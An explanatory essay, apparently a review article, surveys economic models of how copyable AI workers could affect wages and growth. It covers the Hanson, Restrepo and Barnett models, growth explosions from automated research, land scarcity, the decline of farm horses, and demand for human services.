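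That confidence depended on AI advancing gradually through many specialised tools, and on no team finding a few insights that produce a general system. The machine workers now entering offices are language models, which are general and were built without copying a brain. The 2001 model applies to them just as well, because it requires only a computer that can replace a worker. The book's account of ems who fall in love, retire and worry about their copies is harder to apply. AI companies don't need a willing volunteer to make another copy of a model, so low pay depends on whether several companies have models of similar ability.

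### Would the copies be slaves?

Caplan accepts that pay would be low but rejects Hanson's picture of ems as free workers in a competitive market. In Econlib (2016), he argues that investors would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find and motivate them with threats. He points out that slaves, unlike free workers, cannot quit when threatened. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly.

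He also argues that slave owners in the past often used rewards because they did not know what each slave could do, so a demanding quota meant punishing many people who could never have met it. An owner of ems could run a few dozen copies, see how much they produce under extreme pressure, and demand the same from the rest.

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that pain works best for simple physical work, such as rowing a galley, while complex jobs depend on initiative and care. Owners of skilled slaves often let them keep part of their earnings or buy their freedom. Hanson argues that an investor can get most of the same income by lending to a free em: "Debt should be good enough." The first ems would be successful people who volunteered to be scanned, in a world that bans slavery. When wages barely cover the cost of running an em, an owner also has little left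 to take.

Hanson supports this by claiming that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economist Bradley Hansen objected that some statements in Hanson's summary of the literature are wrong. Slaves were about a third of the population of the Southern slave states in 1860.

Neither side has good evidence about skilled workers who cannot quit and whose abilities are known exactly. Caplan relies heavily on one Soviet project, while Hanson relies on studies of people who are free to leave. But the effect on human wages is smaller than the intensity of the debate suggests. If threats make an em produce twice as much on the same hardware, they halve the cost of its work and the pay of anyone who competes with it. In the 2001 model, falling computer prices have the same effect in two years.

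Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* describes a conversation in which two economists agreed on the main result, that machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people would consume much more.

### Could the law limit copying?

Governments could keep wages up by limiting the number of machine workers. Hanson accepts this in *The Age of Em*, but thinks it would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. If one country banned copying, another would allow it. IEEE Spectrum's article predicts a large black market wherever enforcement is not draconian.

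In the lawyer example, a law that allowed only 1,000 machine lawyers would keep pay at $50,000 and tempt people to run illegal copies, each of which would make a profit of $40,000 a year. That profit would approach $50,000 as computers got cheaper. However, a few hidden copies would hardly affect pay. Pushing it down to $10,000 would take 8,000 more copies, along with the hardware and electricity to run them. Lowering wages across a whole economy would require enough machine workers to fill a great many data centres, which are harder to hide than software.

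Hanson also warned in 1994 that delay could make things worse. Computers would keep improving during a ban, so when it ended, the change would be more sudden and the first people to be copied would have a bigger advantage. This is a reason to avoid a temporary ban, but a weaker reason to avoid a limit that governments can maintain or relax gradually.

Hanson preferred to tax copies and give the money to those who lose out. With a tax of $10,000 a year on each machine lawyer, copying would stop when pay fell to $20,000. There would be 5,000 lawyers, and if all 1,000 human lawyers stayed in the profession, the 4,000 copies would pay $40 million a year in tax. That would give each human lawyer another $40,000, for a total of $60,000, compared with $100,000 before the machines arrived. Hanson noted that if you count each copy as a person, this taxes the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

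## How fast would an economy with machine workers grow?

Output in Hanson's calibration grows by 45% a year because the computers that replace workers keep getting cheaper. An economy could also grow quickly with machines that never got cheaper or better, as long as they could build more of themselves. Today, factories can make equipment much faster than a society can raise people to use it, so a shortage of labour limits growth. Economists broadly agree that machine workers would loosen this limit, but disagree about how completely, how soon, and what would run short next.

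### Machines that build machines

When machines are perfect substitutes for people, output is A × K + B × L, and the second term soon becomes too small to matter. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, as Trammell and Korinek point out. Let society invest a share s of its output, and let a share d of the machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows at the rate

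s × A − d

Suppose a machine can build a fifth of another machine in a year, society invests half its output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The number of machines then keeps growing by 5% a year, even without new inventions. If inventors also double A, the amount each machine can produce in a year, every ten years, the growth rate rises over time.

| Year | Machines one machine builds in a year | Growth in the number of machines | Number of machines | Number if A had stayed at 0.2 |
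|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 15% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 35% | 28 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 75% | 5,400 | 4.5 |

Output grows faster still, because each machine also produces more. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about preferences, the acceleration would not stop even though people might save less as they get richer, because the return on saving rises along with A.

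The example leaves out land and minerals. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy where these receive a fixed share of income. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by that share. If land receives 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. With the same technological progress, an economy that still needs workers, and where capital receives a third of income, grows by 1.5%. Scarce land prevents endless acceleration but allows very fast growth. Growth would be slower if land's share of income rose as land became scarcer. So far that share is below 5% and not noticeably rising.

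### Machines that do research

Machines might take over research before they take over most production. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI is on track to do most of AI companies' research and development within a few years.

In a standard model of research, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

A^(−β) × L^λ

where A now stands for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find: when technology is 1% more advanced, progress is about β% slower. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work. Steady progress requires more and more researchers, and in the long run technology grows λ/β times as fast as their number.

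Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. At that value, if the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by about 0.33% a year. Replacing every researcher with machines, while people still did the other work, would raise this only to about 0.5%, because research would depend on the number of machines and producing them would still take human labour.

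The change could still bring a large, temporary burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips is growing fast. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to develop machines that can do everyone else's work too.

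### The condition for accelerating growth

Now let capital contribute to both production and research. With a constant population, output is proportional to A × K^α, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) × K^ξ. Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital grows by 1%, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the percentage by which research speeds up. Trammell and Korinek show that growth accelerates if

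ξ / (1 − α) > β

Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1%, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. In total, capital grows by 1/(1 − α)%, which is 1.5% if α is a third and 10% if α is 0.9. The extra capital speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α)%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows research by β%. If the speedup is larger than the slowdown, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if the slowdown is larger, growth slows unless the population grows.

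When the condition holds, output in the model becomes infinite on a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II explosion. For example, if technology starts out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its level, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third about 6, and technology becomes infinite after 50 years. No real economy can do this, so the sensible interpretation is that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

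If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. We can then work out how large α must be for each estimate that Trammell and Korinek collect.

| Area of research | Estimate of λ/β | Growth accelerates if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Whole economy, allowing for falling average ability | 3/5 | 0.40 |
| AI software | more than 1 | 0 |
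| Semiconductors | about 5 | 0 |

Capital receives roughly a third of income today, so neither estimate for the whole economy implies that growth would accelerate if machines took over only research. Both imply acceleration, by a wide margin, if machines also took over production and land, with 5% of income, were the only input still scarce.

The second estimate is higher because researchers' average ability seems to have fallen as their number grew, which made extra researchers look less useful than they would be at constant ability. A laboratory that copies its best AI researcher would avoid this problem. In semiconductors, the number of researchers has grown only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. In AI software, it has also grown more slowly than efficiency, but the gap is smaller. The estimates from these two industries may be too high, because both also benefit from discoveries made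 elsewhere.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others and funding comes from a growing economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, also connects AI research to the wider economy. Trammell and Korinek report that it predicts nearly complete automation of research within several years and rapid growth afterwards, though they consider parts of its calibration speculative.

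Output growth does not keep accelerating in the version of Restrepo's model where AI does scientific research. It settles at the growth rate of compute times (1 + 1/β). If β is 3 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by about 27%, with 20 percentage points coming from using more compute in production and nearly 7 from better technology. This result depends on Restrepo's assumption that compute grows at a constant rate. But firms pay for chips and power stations out of current output, and a richer economy could afford to build them faster. His formula is a good guide only if something else, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, keeps compute growing at a steady rate.

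### Weak links

The acceleration condition assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which enough capital can always make up for a shortage of labour. If tasks are instead complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, a few tasks that machines cannot do are enough to hold back the whole economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) illustrate this with two extreme cases in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI became infinitely productive at everything software now does, output would rise by only about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. If it became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, the gain would be 18% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

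Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that the direct effect of superintelligence on output could be modest, because production also requires physical tasks. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants are only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. A superintelligence would have a much larger effect if it could invent better ways to do the physical tasks.

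To get 18%, Jones and Tonetti also assume that nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a similar formula but let workers move to the tasks that machines cannot do. The table applies each assumption to a simple economy where people start evenly spread over all tasks and are equally good at each. The elasticity is 0.3, and machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they take over.

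| Share of tasks left to people | Output multiplies by, if nobody changes jobs | Output multiplies by, if displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A quarter | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 720 |

Most of the gain comes near the end of automation, when a large workforce can concentrate on a few remaining tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The growth rate depends on how long automation takes. A 72-fold increase in output is 24% a year over 20 years, but only 9% a year over 50.

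Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks always need people, so we could not tell from growth statistics which case we were in.

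For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Their faster scenario may also be too slow, since even the computer industry needed people to develop its machines. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses, mainly because the blogger expects earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes such differences largely to economists taking weak links more seriously. But two people could accept every number in the table above and still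 disagree about growth if one expected machines to do 95% of tasks by 2045 and the other by 2075. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

### Experiments, energy and regulation

Machines that can do every research task may still have to wait for results. Suppose each new generation of batteries takes a year to test and is 10% better than the last. Extra researchers could test more designs at once but could not start on the next generation any sooner, so batteries would improve by at most 10% a year. The estimates of λ/β cannot rule out such a limit for the whole economy, because two tiny numbers can have the same ratio of 1/3 as two large ones. Trammell and Korinek think large AI systems might divide up research better than people can. They also note that progress may depend on data from real economic activity, which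 virtual researchers could not speed up by themselves.

Faster research could also weaken the incentive to pay for it. An inventor profits from a new process only until somebody finds a better one. If machines cut that time from ten years to ten weeks, fewer firms would invest.

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to "explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. One possible limit is land, but they note that built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output needed land in strict proportion, it could grow almost 70-fold before using all of it. That growth would take 16 years at 30% a year. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth.

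Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the rules that have held back nuclear power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out. They accept that the need for large data centres makes AI easier to control, but expect better software and cheaper chips to make enforcement harder over time.

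They find slow automation more persuasive than most of the other objections, because a 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years comes to only 12% a year. But they doubt that automation would take that long, because they expect the computing power available for AI to grow quickly enough to close the gap between easy and hard tasks within about 40 years.

The cost of a machine worker matters too. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could grow by more than 30% a year with no technological progress at all if a machine worker cost less than

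$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that society invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on the price of enough computing power to match a brain, so investing 20% of output would suffice. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, society would have to invest everything. Their estimate also leaves out robot bodies. At $100,000 each, about what they say an industrial welding robot costs, the required share would be 83%. Many jobs need no robot, and prices should fall as production expands, but this makes the result much less secure for physical work.

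Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives. They consider each objection to it unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one succeeds can be much higher. If five objections each had an independent 15% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 56%. They argue that the real chance is lower than such a calculation implies, because several of the objections depend on the same things, such as how easily buyers can replace the output of one task with that of another.

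### Does faster growth raise wages?

If machines took over research but production still needed people, faster growth would be good for workers because better technology would make their labour more valuable. Faster investment would also help them by keeping labour scarce relative to machines.

Extra capital has no such effect once machines are perfect substitutes for people. In the thirty-year example at the start of this section, the number of machines rises 5,400-fold but the wage does not change.

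Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy where machines can build machines unaided but making consumer goods still requires people. If capital receives a third of the income from making consumer goods and the number of machines grows by 15% a year, consumption and wages both grow by 5% a year, and labour's share stays at two-thirds. They treat this as a technical possibility because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between people and machines in making consumer goods.

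## Could wages fall below what a person needs to live?

Restrepo's proof that AGI cannot lower total wages assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Production also needs land, energy and minerals, and investment cannot create more land. In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that such limits could eventually push wages below subsistence. He puts the chance at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. Even if wages fell that far, he thinks people could still live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

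### Copying everything except the land

Barnett begins with the usual argument for constant returns. If a second Earth appeared with the same people, factories and fields, the two planets together would produce twice as much as one. But investors can duplicate only the factories and, once AGI exists, the workers. He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is technology, L is all workers (people and machines), K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to one, and in a competitive market c is the share of income that goes to landowners. If labour and capital both grow by a factor g while land and technology stay the same, output grows by a factor of only g^(1−c). The wage is therefore multiplied by g^(−c).

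| | Land share 5% | Land share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wage after labour and capital grow 100-fold | × 0.79 | × 0.25 |
| Improvement in technology that would offset this | × 1.26 | × 4.0 |
| Years needed for that improvement at 1% a year | 23 | 139 |
| Growth in labour and capital that cuts the wage by 90% | × 10^20 | × 2,200 |

The last row applies to someone who earns ten times what they need to live. Crowding alone would take an extremely long time to make that person destitute if the land share is 5%, but at 30% it could happen within the range of expansion that some growth models predict for this century.

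Capital can also lag behind labour. Barnett points out that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting. If the exponents are 0.65 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.05 for land, then a hundredfold increase in workers with only a doubling of capital cuts the wage to about a quarter of its old level. The shortage of capital could bring wages down quickly, but Barnett thinks AGI might relieve it by speeding up construction and invention.

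### How long could technology keep up?

A larger workforce also has more ideas. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) weighs this benefit against the crowding of natural resources and finds that a somewhat larger human population would probably raise income per person in the long run. The economy-wide estimate of research productivity that Trammell and Korinek cite suggests the same for machines. It implies that a hundredfold increase in researchers would eventually make technology about 4.6 times as advanced, more than enough to offset even a 30% land share.

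Barnett accepts that wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore stop at some point, and after that every further expansion of labour and capital lowers the wage.

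The calculation shows that progress will end but gives little indication of when. If productivity grows at 1% a year, it will be about 2.7 times as high in 2125 as it is now, which is far below any physical limit. Such limits would lower wages by then only if AGI compressed a very long period of discovery into a century. Barnett's 2-in-3 estimate therefore depends either on very fast progress that then stops, or on capital and other inputs growing more slowly than the number of machine workers in the meantime.

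He also explains why wages might fall below subsistence, the level where they stopped in the economies Malthus described. When people are the only workers, wages too low to live on eventually shrink the workforce, and the shortage of labour pushes pay back up. But machine workers can keep multiplying as long as the wage covers their own costs. A human body uses about 100 watts day and night, or 300 watt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour working day. A machine that worked without breaks at a person's pace could draw 300 watts and still use no more energy per hour of work. Barnett expects machines to do better, since they would not get tired or lose concentration.

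### Is land scarce enough to matter?

According to Eden and Kuruc, less than 5% of the world's income still goes to natural resources, and that share has shown no trend for half a century, although the human population doubled. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a hard resource limit is unlikely to hold back growth in the foreseeable future. They add that the rare-earth metals used in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so firms could keep extracting them if they had enough energy.

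The 5% figure covers minerals, fossil fuels, timber, cropland and pasture, but leaves out urban land, so it understates what people pay for location. Eden and Kuruc expect the share to stay low partly because they think future populations will be close in size to past ones. A machine population that doubled every year would soon exceed that size.

Barnett's formula keeps land's share constant however scarce land becomes. The share would rise if other inputs could not easily replace land. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.5, and land starts with 5% of income. Output is then

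Y = 1 / (0.05/W + 0.95/X)

where X combines labour and capital. If X grows from 1 to 100 while W stays at 1, output rises only 17-fold, land's share climbs to 84%, and the wage falls by 97%. Technology would have to improve 35-fold to prevent the fall, compared with 1.26-fold when the share stays at 5%. Today's small share is therefore weak evidence about a much larger economy, because both formulas fit it equally well.

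### Cheap goods and expensive food

The average wage can hold steady while what it buys changes greatly. In the earlier example of a hundredfold expansion with a constant land share of 5%, if technology improves by the 26% needed to keep the wage steady, output rises a hundredfold, and so does the rent on each hectare. A day's pay still buys as much of the average product as before, but it rents only a hundredth as much land.

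Goods that need no land become about 20% cheaper in this economy. But if land makes up 30% of the cost of food, and farming technology also improves by 26%, food becomes about 3.2 times as expensive. A worker who used to spend a third of their pay on food would need slightly more than all of it to buy the same amount. Housing prices in a crowded city could rise even more, since land is often a larger part of the cost.

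Landowners gain from the same change. If people initially earn 65 units from work and 5 from land, then without better technology this expansion cuts their wages to 52 but raises their rents to 397. Wages and rents combined still rise, as Restrepo expects.

Barnett imagines machine workers bidding up the price of land until a person cannot earn enough to eat. Noah Smith has a similar worry about energy in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He notes that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for export may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Smith expects most governments to restrict AI's energy use, or tax AI's owners, before people starve.

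### How similar would machines have to be to people?

So far machines have been perfect substitutes for people. If they are imperfect substitutes, more machines make each person's work more valuable, while the shortage of land makes it less valuable. Trammell and Korinek work out which effect is stronger when all technological progress goes into improving machines. Wages rise only if

ᾱ > ρ

where ᾱ is the share of income that does not go to land, and ρ equals 1 − 1/ε, with ε the elasticity of substitution between people and machines. This is the same as requiring ε to be less than one divided by land's share. The limit is 20 if land receives 5% of income and about 3.3 if it receives 30%.

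The table shows what happens to the wage if machines multiply output by 1,000.

| Elasticity between people and machines | Wage, land share 5% | Wage, land share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 26 | × 7.2 |
| 10 | × 1.4 | × 0.14 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | × 0.70 | × 0.05 |

If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 2, roughly the value between workers with more and less education, people do well in both cases. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, the wage settles at a constant level in the long run, even if technology improves people's work as much as machines'. This happens because investors keep adding machines until the return on them falls to the minimum they will accept.

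Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that people who expect wages to collapse often leave out a necessary assumption, that returns diminish. They ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. With constant returns, that kilowatt-hour could produce a lot of valuable goods, so the power station's owner would charge a lot for it and the person's wage need not fall. If progress favours no particular use of capital, wages reliably fall only when returns diminish and machines are close to perfect substitutes for workers.

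Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Trammell gives no probability that the conditions will hold, and he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's. He also thinks wages could fall without a shortage of land if owners turned the equipment people use into robots, as they did in the bread economy.

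### What happened to the horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labour became worth less than their upkeep. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920 and 97% in 1960.

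In 1956, about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least a day of farm work, mostly to pull light equipment such as planters (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). But two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year. Of the animals that disappeared from farms that year, 49% became animal food, mainly for dogs and cats. Horses and mules still had a comparative advantage in light work, but that work did not earn enough to feed them all year.

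Feed was getting cheaper, so the price of food cannot explain the collapse. Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the scarce inputs were urban land for stables and the human time needed to raise and care for horses. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Horses disappeared from towns and other non-farm places before they disappeared from farms. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 760 million hours of animal care a year, almost as much as the 940 million hours they saved in the fields.

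Farmland also had better uses than feeding horses. A mature horse ate the crop from about three acres a year whether it worked or not. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, which freed land for crops that people would buy. The tractor also reduced the value of a horse's work. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South that found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. Cheap feed lowered one cost of keeping a horse, but the value of the horse's work fell further.

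Maxwell Tabarrok expects high wages, and for the same reasons he thinks people will avoid the fate of horses. He argues that engines beat horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people is uneven. Horses also could not drive tractors, and the extra income from mechanisation went to goods that horses could not help to make.

His first point is the weakest. Horses could find their own way home, heal from injuries and produce more horses, which engines could not, but these abilities did not save most of them. The second and third points are stronger, but both depend on whether people can do something with the new tools, or for the new customers, that a machine worker could not do more cheaply.

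Wages could fall below subsistence because machine workers can be copied. As long as a task pays more than it costs to run another machine worker, somebody will build one. Farmers could similarly order another tractor much faster than they could breed and train another team of horses. If machines are cheap enough, even the work where AI's lead is smallest will pay a person less than they need to live.

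The comparison with horses is a better guide to wages than to survival, because owners decided how many horses to keep, and horses had no savings, property or vote. The number of horses and other equines had recovered to 5.3 million by 1999, almost all kept for recreation.

### Why three models give different answers

Restrepo, Hanson and Barnett all assume that machines can eventually replace people at essentially any work. They reach different conclusions about wages because their other assumptions differ.

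| | Other scarce inputs | What limits compute | Technology growth | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | None, so returns are constant | A finite stock that grows without bound | None needed in the main model once machines can do all work | Total wages at least as high as before AGI |
| Hanson | None named, but returns diminish (the exponents add up to 0.77) | The cost of computers, which halves every two years | 1% a year, apart from cheaper computers | Fall as fast as computer prices |
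| Barnett | Land and other resources that investment cannot expand | How fast firms can make hardware, and in the end energy and land | Perhaps rapid at first, then stops at physical limits | May rise for years, then probably fall below subsistence |

The first two models differ in what happens when computers become cheaper. In Restrepo's economy, owners can buy more compute without lowering what each unit earns, so investors gain and the wage does not change.

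In Hanson's model, buying more computers lowers what each one earns, and the wage falls too. This requires both diminishing returns and falling computer prices. If computer prices stopped falling, the model's wage would stay constant in steady growth, even with diminishing returns. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to live if machines could be sustained for less.

In Barnett's argument, scarce land lowers the wage once technology stops improving, so computers don't have to get cheaper forever. But the wage stops falling when it no longer covers the cost of another machine worker. If a machine that replaces one person costs $40 a day and the person needs $10 a day to live, the wage stops falling at $40. It is less than the person needs only if the machine's cost drops below $10, or if machines make land and energy so expensive that food and shelter cost more than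 $40.

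## Which work would people still pay other people to do?

In the models so far, a worker's pay eventually cannot exceed the cost of a machine that does the same job. That limit does not apply if buyers value a service because a person provides it. A family that wants a human priest at a funeral won't accept a robot that performs the same rite, however little it costs. The priest's pay depends on what families can afford and how many priests there are, so it can rise as families get richer.

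### A 5% share for people

Hanson tried this out as a variation on his 2001 model, suggesting that there might be status in being served by a real human. If services that only people can perform always receive a share s of output, the average wage is

w = s × Y / H

where Y is output and H is the number of people. Wages then rise with output per person, even after machines have taken over everything else.

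In his example, labour's share falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero. The economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18, because part of it still depends on the slow-growing human population. Output then grows by about 36% a year (31% if compounded continuously, as the 45% in his main example is), and wages grow by about 34%. The fall in labour's share would cut wages by 80% at a given level of output, but with that wage growth they would recover within about five and a half years.

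The result depends on Hanson's assumption that the share stays at 5%. If the share shrank by 25% a year while output grew at the same pace, the wage would hardly rise.

### Why richer buyers might want more human service

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that spending on work done by people will hold up fairly well. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of the value, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

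Imas bases his main argument on the history of farming. Farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% now. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He expects the next shift to favour human services because richer households already devote a larger share of their spending to them. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

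In an experimental study by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In a second experiment, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI.

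These experiments show that people pay for exclusivity and that AI weakens it. They are weaker evidence about nurses or teachers, whose patients and pupils rarely mind sharing them. Because 21% is still more than zero, a company could also sell limited editions of what its machines make.

Imas reports that relational industries employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure includes a lot of work that customers would happily leave to a machine, such as filling out a doctor's insurance forms. He claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will stay at its present level.

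### Care, sport, religion and oversight

Korinek expects some reasons for employing people after AGI to fade fairly soon, including distrust of machines, the time it takes to build robots, and laws that require a human judge or doctor. He thinks many professionals will for a while be a "human veneer" who pass on an AI's advice. He considers other reasons more fundamental, including human connection, human identity, religion and the oversight of AI.

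Connection matters most in work such as therapy and childcare. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind distinguishes between understanding what somebody feels and feeling it with them. Machines are already good at understanding feelings, but he sees no progress on sharing them, and doesn't expect any unless someone builds a conscious machine. A dying patient who wants another being to share their suffering therefore has a reason to want a person. People filing tax returns don't need anyone to share their feelings, so they have no such reason to want a human accountant, even a friendly one.

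In sport and the arts, spectators want to see what a human being can do. Susskind gives the example of chess, which was more popular in 2022 than it had been in fifty years, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and by 2017 human players added little even when partnered with a machine. Religious work may also last, because many believers think that only people have souls.

Oversight is harder to classify. MIT Sloan (2026) describes research predicting that checking AI's output will become scarce and valuable work. But if customers care only whether the check is accurate, a better machine can take it over. Korinek makes the narrower argument that only people can decide what counts as acting in line with human values, because the values are theirs. He thinks even this role may shrink as AI gets better at predicting what people want. It is also unclear how many paid jobs it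 would provide.

Some jobs have already survived the invention of machines that could do them. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an article from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), points out that hotels still hire pianists even though the player piano dates from 1895. The United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. However, one reader of the article calculated that the number of musicians per head has roughly halved since 1900. The article also cites 1.9 million waiters as evidence that their job has survived the ordering tablet. This example is less convincing because a tablet can take orders but can't carry plates.

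### Would new products crowd people out?

Philip Trammell accepts that a taste for human services could in principle keep labour's share high. He gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where a consumer's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this consumer has no strong preference for human services. But each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction than the last, and prices depend on how much the extra unit adds. If L stays at 1 while K grows, machine-made goods eventually become so cheap that almost all spending goes to human services.

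Trammell thinks this is unlikely, because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. The last column of the table shows labour's share if the number of kinds of machine-made goods grows as fast as their total quantity and people value each new kind as much as the first.

| Quantity of machine-made goods | Labour's share if the range of goods is fixed | Labour's share if the range grows with the quantity |
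|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

Imas and Trammell debated this question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026. Trammell imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia who sees that people will one day have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could want, and concludes that they will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of income. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of American GDP, according to Trammell's essay.

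Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. If patients will pay extra for a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person, that doctor belongs to the relational sector even if machines do everything else. He granted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made products arrived fast enough without a similar flow of new human-provided ones. Trammell said either outcome was possible.

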